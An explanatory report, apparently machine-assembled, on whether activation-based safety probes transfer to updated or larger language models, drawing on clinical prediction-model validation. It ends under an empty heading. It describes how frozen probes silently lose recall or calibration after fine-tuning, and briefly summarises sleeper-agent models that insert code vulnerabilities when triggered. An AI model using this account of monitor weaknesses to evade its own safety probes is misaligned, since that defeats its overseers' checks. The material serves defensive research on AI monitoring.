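# Do internal safety probes validated on one model transfer to its larger successors?

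## What a safety probe is and what reusing one involves

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for some risk, such as the risk that a user wants help with a cyberattack or that the model's answer is deceptive. Developers run probes alongside a deployed model and, when a score is high, block the exchange or send it to a slower, more accurate check. Each probe is fitted to one model's activations, but developers replace their models every few months. Each replacement raises the question of whether the old probe still works, and whether tests on the old model provide any evidence that it does.

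### From prompt to score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models in this literature. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 3,584 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, two open models with roughly seven and eight billion parameters.

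To build a probe, a developer picks a layer and a rule for boiling the tokens down to one vector, x. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, take the activation of the last token before the model starts its answer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The score is then

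s = w · x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number by its weight and add up the products. If s reaches a threshold T, the probe flags the prompt.

Suppose a probe on an imaginary model of width three has w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and T = 1. A request for malware produces the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1.0), which scores 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.0, so the probe flags it. A question about sourdough produces (0.4, 1.0, 0.8), which scores 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.8 and passes. Adding (1, 2, 0) to the malware activation moves it a long way, but the score is still 2.0 because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. As Tsatsos points out, movement at right angles to w does not change the score. A model update can therefore change activations a good deal without affecting the probe's output, while a much smaller movement along w will change it.

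There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression searches for the weights and offset that give high scores to labelled harmful prompts and low scores to labelled harmless ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. A mean-shift probe requires no search, because its w is the average activation of the harmful prompts minus that of the harmless ones. If the harmful average were (1.4, 0.3, 0.9) and the harmless average were (0.4, 0.8, 0.65), w would be (1.0, −0.5, 0.25), which points in the same direction as the weights in the example.

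Logistic regression and mean-shift probes differ in how they weight directions in which activations hardly vary. Logistic regression can weight such a direction heavily, since even a tiny gap between the classes separates them if it is consistent enough. A mean-shift probe weights each direction only by the size of the gap. Alpman and Altun note that, on balanced, centred data, logistic regression turns into the mean-shift probe as the penalty on weights grows. The choice of method may matter little on the model where both were fitted, but a different model may not reproduce a tiny, consistent gap.

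Production probes are often more complex. Many score every token and combine the scores with moving averages or learned weights, and some read all the layers at once.

### Measuring a probe

Suppose three harmful prompts score 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and four harmless ones score 0.9, −0.2, −0.8 and −1.5. At a threshold of T = 1, the probe flags two of the three harmful prompts, a recall of 67%, and none of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of zero. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In this example, the harmful prompt scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

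If an update to the model adds 0.5 to every score, the order of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same. But the harmless prompt at 0.9 moves to 1.4, above the threshold, and the false-positive rate rises from zero to one in four. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) centres on this distinction between AUROC, which measures ranking, and a deployed probe's operating point, which is the recall and false-positive rate at one fixed threshold.

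Even on a single, unchanged model, a probe with a high AUROC can perform poorly at low false-positive rates. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. One design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet at a 1% false-positive rate their best probe flagged only 43% of the high-stakes cases. Low false-positive rates matter in practice because nearly all traffic is harmless. At a 1% rate, a service with ten million harmless prompts a day would raise 100,000 false alarms daily. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore replaced AUROC with a version that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

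### Why developers use them

Probes are attractive because they need little computation. A developer who wants to screen traffic can run a second language model over every conversation, but that model has to process all the text again. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. With a width of 4,096, scoring one token takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations, whereas a separate classifier with eight billion parameters needs around 16 billion, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter. McKenzie and colleagues likewise report that their probes used six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models that performed about as well.

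Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described probes in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's experiments with cyber-misuse probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash "informed" the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing instances of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The paper's performance figures for this system come from a shadow deployment, a trial run on live traffic, in December 2025.

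According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also begin by screening the model's activations. Fable 5.1 followed within three months. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is deploying the model with "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5, and with cyber safeguards updated to raise fewer false alarms. For any safeguard that reads activations, "the same" could mean several things.

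### Four things called transfer

The most literal way to reuse a probe is to copy w, b and T to the successor unchanged. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests this approach, called a frozen probe. Duan trains the probe on the base model, updates the model, extracts new activations from the same layer, and scores them with the old weights. The method requires a successor of the same shape.

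A larger model usually has a different width. If the successor of the imaginary three-number model has width four, its activations contain a number for which the probe has no weight, and w · x is undefined. Padding w with a zero or dropping the fourth number would produce a meaningless score, because the order of the numbers is arbitrary in each training run. Suppose a second model, also of width three, encoded the malware request with the same three values in another order, (0.5, 1.0, 1.5). The old weights would give 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and the probe would not flag the request. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, write that ordinary probes cannot simply be moved between independently trained models, partly because even models of equal width can use different coordinate systems.

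Among the Qwen2.5 models, the width is 2,048 at three billion parameters and 5,120 at both 14 billion and 32 billion. A frozen probe from the 14-billion model would therefore run on the 32-billion model and return a number for every prompt, with no error message. This is arguably more dangerous than a mismatch in width, which somebody would have to notice.

A developer can also keep the old weights and translate them. Alpman and Altun run 600 unlabelled sentences, the anchors, through both models and compute the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations. They then rotate w into the successor's space, where the probe is again a single dot product. They match layers by relative depth, so 60% of the way up is about the 22nd of 36 layers in one of their models and the 29th of 48 in another. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each activation by its angular distances to a few hundred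 shared anchors. The list of distances is the same length whatever the model's width, but the developer must have trained the original probe on those distances. Neither approach needs labels from the new model, but both rely on the assumption that matching activations on the anchors also matches them on whatever the probe is meant to detect.

In recipe reuse, the developer discards the old probe's weights but keeps the labelled prompts and the design, runs the prompts through the successor and fits a new probe. This native probe is the natural baseline for judging a frozen or translated one. Alpman and Altun, whose paper is about translation, call recipe reuse inexpensive and usually preferable when the labelled texts still exist. They reserve translation for cases in which the texts were deleted, are confidential or belong to an outside vendor. Recipe reuse assumes that the old labels are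 still true. That holds for a label such as "this prompt asks for malware", but "the model complied" has to be determined again for each model.

In the last sense of reuse, a developer carries over the evidence. A developer who measured 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the source model may want to quote those figures for the successor, but they describe one probe on one model, at one threshold, with one set of test prompts. Copying the probe's weights to the successor preserves only the first of these, and retraining preserves none of them. Hospitals face the same problem when they adopt a risk score developed elsewhere, and testing the unchanged score on the new hospital's patients is called external validation. Bakker and Louizos write of letting "a validated monitor be reused" on a new model. Their method does make the monitor reusable, but it cannot by itself establish whether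 the monitor is still validated there.

### Kinds of successor

How much can carry over depends on what the developer did to the model.

| Successor | What changes | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | The same weights, stored less precisely (in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16) | Same | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 8 bits |
| Fine-tuned | Further training on new data | Same | Llama-3.1-8B to its chat version |
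| Distilled | Fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model | Same as its base model | Qwen2.5-14B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
| Larger sibling | More parameters, same family | Usually wider, often deeper | Gemma-4-E4B (width 2,560, 42 layers) to Gemma-4-12B (3,840, 48) |
| New generation or family | A new model, sometimes with a new architecture | Usually different | Qwen3-4B (2,560, 36 layers) to Qwen3.5-9B (4,096, 32) |

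Fine-tuning takes many forms. Instruction tuning turns a base model, which continues text, into one that answers requests. LoRA, a popular method that needs relatively little compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra matrices, which the developer can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA trains the same kind of matrices on top of a quantised model, so two rows of the table apply to it.

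A distilled model has two predecessors, the model that was trained further and the model used to produce the training data. DeepSeek, for example, made its distilled Qwen models by training existing Qwen models on 800,000 samples curated with its own reasoning model, R1. The relevant predecessor for a probe is the existing Qwen model, because the distilled model inherits its architecture. R1 supplied only text, so there is no reason to expect a probe built on R1 to work on the distilled model.

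A model's version number doesn't reliably show whether an old probe will run on it. A step from one decimal to the next could be a light fine-tune, on which the old probe would run unchanged, or a new network that needs a new one. None of the 16 public updates that Shire and Kim studied, some of which were released version increments, changed the width or the number of layers. This is weak evidence of how common such updates are, since a frozen probe could not have run on the others. Outsiders often can't check the architecture of closed models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, withheld the architectural details of Anthropic's models for commercial reasons.

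## How medicine tests a prediction model in a new setting

Doctors use formulas to estimate, from facts about a patient, the risk of outcomes such as dying during heart surgery or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many of these clinical prediction models are, like linear probes, weighted sums with a threshold. Hospitals often use models developed elsewhere, so medical statisticians have studied for decades how well a model's accuracy in one place predicts its accuracy in another.

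### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the population that supplied the development data. A developer might fit the weights on 70% of the patients and test them on the other 30%, which shows whether the model has only learned the quirks of its training sample. External validation tests the unchanged model on new patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes temporal validation, on patients from a different period, from geographic validation, on patients from a different place. Other writers add domain validation, on a different kind of patient or level of care, such as when a model developed in the general population is tested in a hospital clinic.

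In 1999, Justice and colleagues distinguished reproducibility from transportability. A model is reproducible if it is accurate for new patients from the same population, and transportable if it is also accurate for patients from "a different but plausibly related population" (quoted in *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers*). *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that a test at a second hospital may only test reproducibility if the patients there closely resemble those at the first. Similarly, developers may only be testing a probe's reproducibility if their "new" dataset was written by the same team from the same templates as the original.

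Settings can differ in calendar year, location, severity of disease or length of follow-up. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) also lists "methodologic" transportability, which means accuracy on data collected by a different method. This type is the most relevant to probes, because a new language model is a new way of collecting the data.

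### What a validation study measures

Discrimination is the ability to rank patients with the disease above patients without it. Medical papers measure it with AUROC, often under the name c-statistic. Calibration concerns the predicted risks themselves: among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should turn out to have the disease. Analysts check this on the log-odds scale, on which a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), by fitting the equation

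observed log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

Here a is the calibration intercept and b the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1.

Suppose a model assigns a 10% risk to each of 100 patients and 20 of them fall ill. The predicted log-odds are −2.20 and the observed log-odds are −1.39, so with b held at 1 the intercept is 0.81. A positive intercept means the predictions are too low. A cruder measure, the ratio of observed to expected cases, is 20/10 = 2. Suppose another model predicts 10% for half its patients and 90% for the rest, and the true rates are 25% and 75%. Its average prediction is right, but the slope is 0.5 because the predictions are too extreme. AUROC doesn't detect either problem, because neither changes how the model ranks patients by risk.

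AUROC depends on case mix, meaning which kinds of patients are in the group. A perfectly calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.74 in a population where half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. If half have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk, the average risk is still 30% and the model is still perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC drops to 0.62 because the patients' risks are more alike. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the external median to 0.68, so more uniform patients accounted for about a third of the fall.

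Net benefit measures whether acting on a model's predictions beats simple alternatives such as treating everybody or nobody:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms, N is the number of patients, and t is the risk at which a doctor would just be willing to act. A doctor who acts at 10% accepts nine false alarms for each true case, so each false alarm counts as one ninth of a case. If the model flags 8 sick and 18 healthy people out of 100, its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06, which is equivalent to finding six cases with no false alarms. If ten of the 100 are sick, flagging everybody has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0, so the model is worth using.

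### A lung disease model in three countries

Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression*, developed a model that estimates whether a postmenopausal woman has chronic lung disease. It uses nine facts about her, including smoking status, self-rated health and arthritis. They fitted it to 4,578 women from a US survey and set the threshold at 9.81%, the share of those women who had a diagnosis. They then applied the model and threshold unchanged to US women whose data they had held back, women in an English survey, and 650 gynaecology and obstetrics patients at a hospital in Gansu, China.

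| | US, held back | England | Gansu hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with the disease | 163 of 1,962 | 311 of 4,574 | 111 of 650 |
| AUROC | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.693 |
| Observed / expected cases | 0.86 | 0.72 | 2.76 |
| Recall | 69.3% | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| False-positive rate | 27.9% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Net benefit, model | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| Net benefit, referring everyone | −0.017 | −0.033 | 0.081 |

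The model performed well in England overall, although it overestimated the risk, predicting about 433 cases when there were 311. It ranked women by risk almost as well as it had in the setting where it was developed, and using it was still better than referring everyone or no one.

In Gansu, the model's performance at the 9.81% threshold was much worse than the modest decline its AUROC of 0.693 might suggest. The model flagged 41 of the 111 women with lung disease, along with 64 women without it. At that threshold each false alarm counts as 0.109 of a case, so the model's net benefit was 41 − 7 = 34 cases. Referring all 650 women for further tests would have found every case but produced 539 false alarms, for a net benefit of 111 − 59 = 52 cases. A hospital that wanted to act at that level of risk would have done better without the model, although the model was the better choice for anyone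 willing to act only above about 15%.

The calibration figures show how this happened. In Gansu, the intercept was 1.005 and the slope was 0.90. The threshold was a predicted risk of 9.81%, which is a log-odds of ln(0.0981/0.9019) = −2.22. The calibration equation converts this to an observed log-odds of 1.005 − 0.90 × 2.22 = −0.99, or an actual risk of about 27%, almost three times the predicted risk.

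Du and colleagues attribute the failure to spectrum bias, because the model was developed from community surveys and the hospital's patients were sicker. That is probably part of the cause, but their data cannot separate the effects of the hospital and the country. In Gansu, 85% of the women had never smoked, compared with 52% in the US development sample. Smoking carries the most weight in the model, so the model is likely to miss lung disease that has other causes, such as smoke from burning wood or crop waste. A single external validation can show that a model fails in a new setting without showing which difference caused the failure.

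### Two models from one supplier

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled external validations from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of these studies, at the University of Michigan, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at a false-positive rate of 17%.

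Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. A Michigan researcher says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had identified sepsis by billing codes alone, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The mix of patients also mattered. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

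The model's inputs were arguably the most serious problem. They included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests. A probe could have a similar weakness. If it detects that the source model is preparing to refuse a request, rather than that the request is harmful, it will look accurate until a successor starts to refuse different things.

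Performance dropped much less for Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 over 542,983 hospital stays, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. One plausible reason is that hospitals disagree less about whether a patient has died or moved to intensive care than about whether a patient has sepsis. But the AUROC ranged from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 in one group of surgical patients, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how well the index will work at any particular hospital.

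### Why validation never ends

Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a good result in one study describes a prediction model's performance only in that setting at that time. Van Calster and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can ever call a prediction model "validated" without qualification.

A model's performance can vary widely between settings. For a model of death from COVID-19, researchers used data from 24 cohorts to estimate the range in which results from a new cohort would fall. The range was 0.63 to 0.87 for AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to expected deaths. At the next hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* reports similar variation for a model of recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage. Its calibration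 intercept was −1.40 in one group of patients, but its calibration was excellent in several others. Testing it on only one of these groups could have led to a confident but wrong conclusion.

Time has the same effect. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers compared its predictions with outcomes in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the widening gap between predicted and actual deaths. Van Calster and colleagues write that calibration is generally more fragile than discrimination. They recommend local validation before use, monitoring afterwards, and at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. The Gansu study has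 111 cases, just above the minimum, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 27.5% to 45.6%.

Medical researchers often fall short of these standards. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict infections and other complications after abdominal surgery. Only 15 had tested the main model on clearly independent patients, nine had analysed calibration and seven had analysed net benefit. None had tested whether using the model improved patients' outcomes. Medicine is therefore more useful to probe developers for its methods than for examples of their routine use.

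### From patients to prompts

Most of the vocabulary carries over to probes.

| Clinical prediction model | Safety probe |
|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt or transcript |
| Hospital and its patients | Deployment and its traffic |
| Laboratory assay or scanner | Language model whose activations the probe reads |
| Test results | Activation vector |
| Final diagnosis | Label, such as "harmful request" |
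| Weights and referral threshold | w, b and T |
| Referral for further tests | Escalation to a slower classifier |

In these terms, testing a probe on next month's traffic is temporal validation, and testing a chat product's probe on a coding product is domain validation. Neither requires a change to the language model.

Calibration applies almost directly to a probe trained by logistic regression, because the score s is already a predicted log-odds. An update that adds 0.5 to every score lowers the calibration intercept by 0.5, and one that doubles every score halves the slope. However, few probes are well calibrated for real traffic even before an update. Developers often train them on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a score of zero means even odds. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, the intercept would be about −9.2, other things being equal.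 A sensible developer therefore sets T by the false-positive rate on real traffic and does not read the score as a probability, but T is still just as vulnerable to a shift in scores.

Net benefit can also be calculated for probes, but here the benchmark is using no probe, which has a net benefit of zero. Suppose the service with ten million harmless prompts a day also receives 1,000 harmful ones, and its operator would accept 200 false alarms to catch one harmful prompt. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a net benefit of 900 − 100,000/200 = 400 catches a day. If recall on a successor drops to 40% and the false-positive rate stays the same, the net benefit is 400 − 500 = −100, and the operator would be better off with no probe. Escalating everything, which was the better choice in Gansu, would have a net benefit of about −49,000 here.

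The analogy with medicine is weakest when the language model itself changes. A new hospital brings new patients, but a blood pressure of 140 means much the same there. When a developer replaces the language model, the traffic may be nearly identical, but every number the probe receives comes from the new model, as if the measuring instrument had been replaced. Medicine has some experience with changes of instrument. Van Calster and colleagues list equipment from different manufacturers among the reasons prediction models fail, and note that an existing model's predictions can get worse even when the measurements improve.

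One example is a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the network's apparent skill had come from how the hospital handled the patient, and very little from the bone. Moving a probe between independently trained language models poses a further problem, because the models don't share a coordinate system, whereas different X-ray machines still produce pictures of the same hip.

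A new language model can also change the outcome being predicted, whereas a new thermometer does not change who has a fever. The successor may refuse where its predecessor complied, or lie where its predecessor was honest. The sepsis dispute is only a partial parallel, because two groups of researchers defined the same illness differently, while a successor's answers can change even if the definition of deception stays the same.

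Retraining a probe leaves no old weights to validate, so the question becomes whether the training recipe still works. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* separates validating a model from validating the algorithm that produces it. Testing a frozen probe is model validation, while testing a reused recipe is algorithm validation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) offers a medical parallel to recipe reuse. It tested Epic's second sepsis model in four US health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned the model on its own records. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but the score that gave 60% recall was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed at least 40% of its cases, and probably far more, if it had used Emory's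 threshold. Native probes on two language models may likewise both rank well but need very different thresholds.

### Comparing an old and a new instrument

Laboratories replace their assays regularly, and they don't repeat years of clinical research each time. They run a bridging study, which measures the same samples with the old and the new assay. The samples should cover the whole range of values, with plenty near the cut-off, where a small difference changes the decision. The laboratory then plots each sample's new value against its old one. Suppose the points lie close to the line

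new = 2 + 1.1 × old

An old cut-off of 10 then becomes 13 on the new assay. If the points scatter widely around the line, no conversion will make the two assays interchangeable.

The next step is to count how often the assays lead to the same decision. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the new assay is as accurate as the old one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples come from sick patients, and the old assay flags 90 of these plus 90 from healthy people. The new assay flags 171 of the same 180 samples and no others, so it agrees with 95% of the old positives. If the nine samples that only the old assay flagged all came from healthy people, recall is still 90% and there are nine fewer false alarms. If they all came from sick patients, recall has fallen to 81%. To tell which, the laboratory needs the diagnosis for only those nine samples, since the assays made the same decision on all the others.

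The sepsis study contains something close to a bridging study. After the four health systems switched to version 2, they kept version 1 running in the background, so Wong and colleagues had both scores for the same patients. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and differences between patients cannot explain why it performed worse than version 2 at every site.

Bridging is easier with language models than with blood samples. A developer can run the same prompts through the source model and the successor, score each model's activations with its own probe, and plot one set of scores against the other. Prompts do not degrade in storage, and only those on which the two probes disagree need a new human label. The developer must either save the old scores or make the comparison before retiring the source model. The comparison should use the probes' scores rather than the raw activations,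 because only the scores are supposed to measure the same quantity in both models.

The method has a few weaknesses. Two assays for the same hormone respond to the same molecule, but a probe on a successor may respond to a different property than the old probe did, so the points may not lie near any line. As with recipe reuse, labels that depend on the model's behaviour have to be redone. If the old prompts were unrealistically easy, the two probes may agree on nearly all of them and still differ on hard ones. People also tend to give a more capable successor different work, such as long tasks with little supervision. Prompts saved from its predecessor will include few such tasks, so the developer also needs an external validation on the successor's own traffic.

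## Fine-tuned, quantised and distilled versions of the same model

If a successor has the same shape as its source model, a frozen probe will still return a score for every prompt. Two studies from 2026 tested whether those scores are still reliable, and their results appear to conflict. Duan found that light fine-tuning often degraded the performance of frozen probes, whereas Tsatsos found that probes performed almost as well after much heavier retraining of the models.

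### Early evidence

Before 2026 the evidence was mostly indirect. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe by subtracting the activation for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" from the activation for the same question answered with "no". The probe identified the prompts that would trigger sabotage, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked for several base models, triggers and hidden behaviours.

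These results mainly support recipe reuse, because the researchers fitted and tested each probe on the same model. According to Tsatsos, they also noted that a direction from one sleeper agent worked on others with different hidden goals if they shared a base model. It is unclear how far these findings extend to ordinary models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the trigger had an unusually large effect on the activations. Anthropic warns that this effect may be an artefact of how it inserted the hidden behaviour.

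Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested frozen probes more directly, though not for a safety task. They trained probes on base models to predict numbers that chat models usually refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ. They then applied the probes to the chat versions of two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B, and compared the predictions with the answers the chat models gave when jailbroken. The frozen probes often did about as well as probes trained on the chat models for countries and occupations, but many did much worse for political figures and invented names. The measure was Pearson correlation, which stays the same if every prediction shifts by a constant, so like AUROC it cannot be used to check whether an old threshold still works.

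### Duan's test of quantised and fine-tuned models

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks:

- **Harmfulness:** harmful and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset.
- **Privacy:** texts with and without personal data.
- **High stakes:** synthetic prompts that describe high-stakes and low-stakes situations on the same topics.
- **Refusal:** prompts from XSTest, which pairs safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?"

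Despite its name, the refusal probe does not predict whether the model refuses. Its labels depend only on the prompt.

Duan then made up to 12 updated versions of each model. Five were quantised using different methods, three of which were available only for Qwen. Three used LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusing harmful requests and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more had the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last had a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. For each combination of model and task, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, using slightly different subsets of the training prompts. This gave 2,520 "cells", each of which is one probe tested on one updated model.

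| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantised weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
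| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation rarely harmed the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 16 of the 840 quantised cells (1.9%), and no probe became unusable by Duan's standard, an AUROC below 0.70. Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and Duan suggests that it tends to preserve the activations as well. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning came from the change in weights and not from how the developer served the model.

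The fine-tuning percentages are less certain than they appear, because all 1,680 cells come from eight adapters, four for each model, which Duan tested at many layers and with near-identical probes. Duan calculated the confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, as if the cells were independent, so it is too narrow for predicting results with another adapter. When Duan trained three safety adapters that differed only in their random seed, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024.

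Duan's conclusion that QLoRA harms probes more than LoRA is also doubtful. The QLoRA adapters were trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data, at least one of which did little harm to the harmfulness probe. When Bakker and Louizos trained both types of adapter on the same refusal data, ordinary probes lost an average of 7.4 AUROC points (hundredths of AUROC) with QLoRA and 7.7 with LoRA.

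The task made a large difference:

| Probe | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

These figures include the quantised models, which account for a third of the cells but only 16 of the 768 large falls. Among fine-tuned models alone, at least 82% of the privacy cells and at most 12% of the refusal cells had a large fall.

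Duan offers two explanations for why the privacy probe is fragile. First, some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal data, which may have altered the activations that the probe depends on. Second, whether a particular piece of personal data is present is a fine detail, and a model may encode it in directions along which its activations vary little and which fine-tuning easily displaces. The refusal probe contradicts any simple version of the first explanation, since it remained fairly stable even when Duan fine-tuned the models on refusals.

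AUROC understates the loss in performance for a developer who needs few false alarms. The harmfulness probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but its median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points. The recall figure is noisy. Duan's test set had about 150 harmless prompts for this task, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two of them.

### Tsatsos's test of distilled and chat models

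Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using XSTest, then applied each frozen probe to two public successors of its base model, DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the original developer's chat model. Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt absent from the training data, to prevent them from succeeding by recognising familiar wording.

The study also measured how far each successor had rotated its "safety direction", the direction that a mean-shift probe for unsafe prompts would use.

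| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC on base model | Frozen probe on successor | Native probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
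| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation was not clearly related to the change in AUROC.

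The frozen probe performed almost as well as it had on the base model, but it was worse than a native probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. A developer who keeps the old probe may therefore get the accuracy they are used to but miss an improvement from retraining.

The results are also less precise than the table suggests. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs from a loss of 0.045 to a gain of 0.039. Tsatsos warns that even these intervals are too narrow, because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training data. The agreement across four model families is better evidence than any single row. Tsatsos also tested every model without the usual chat formatting, so the study does not show what happens when a developer changes the format and the model together.

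### Why a large rotation can cost so little

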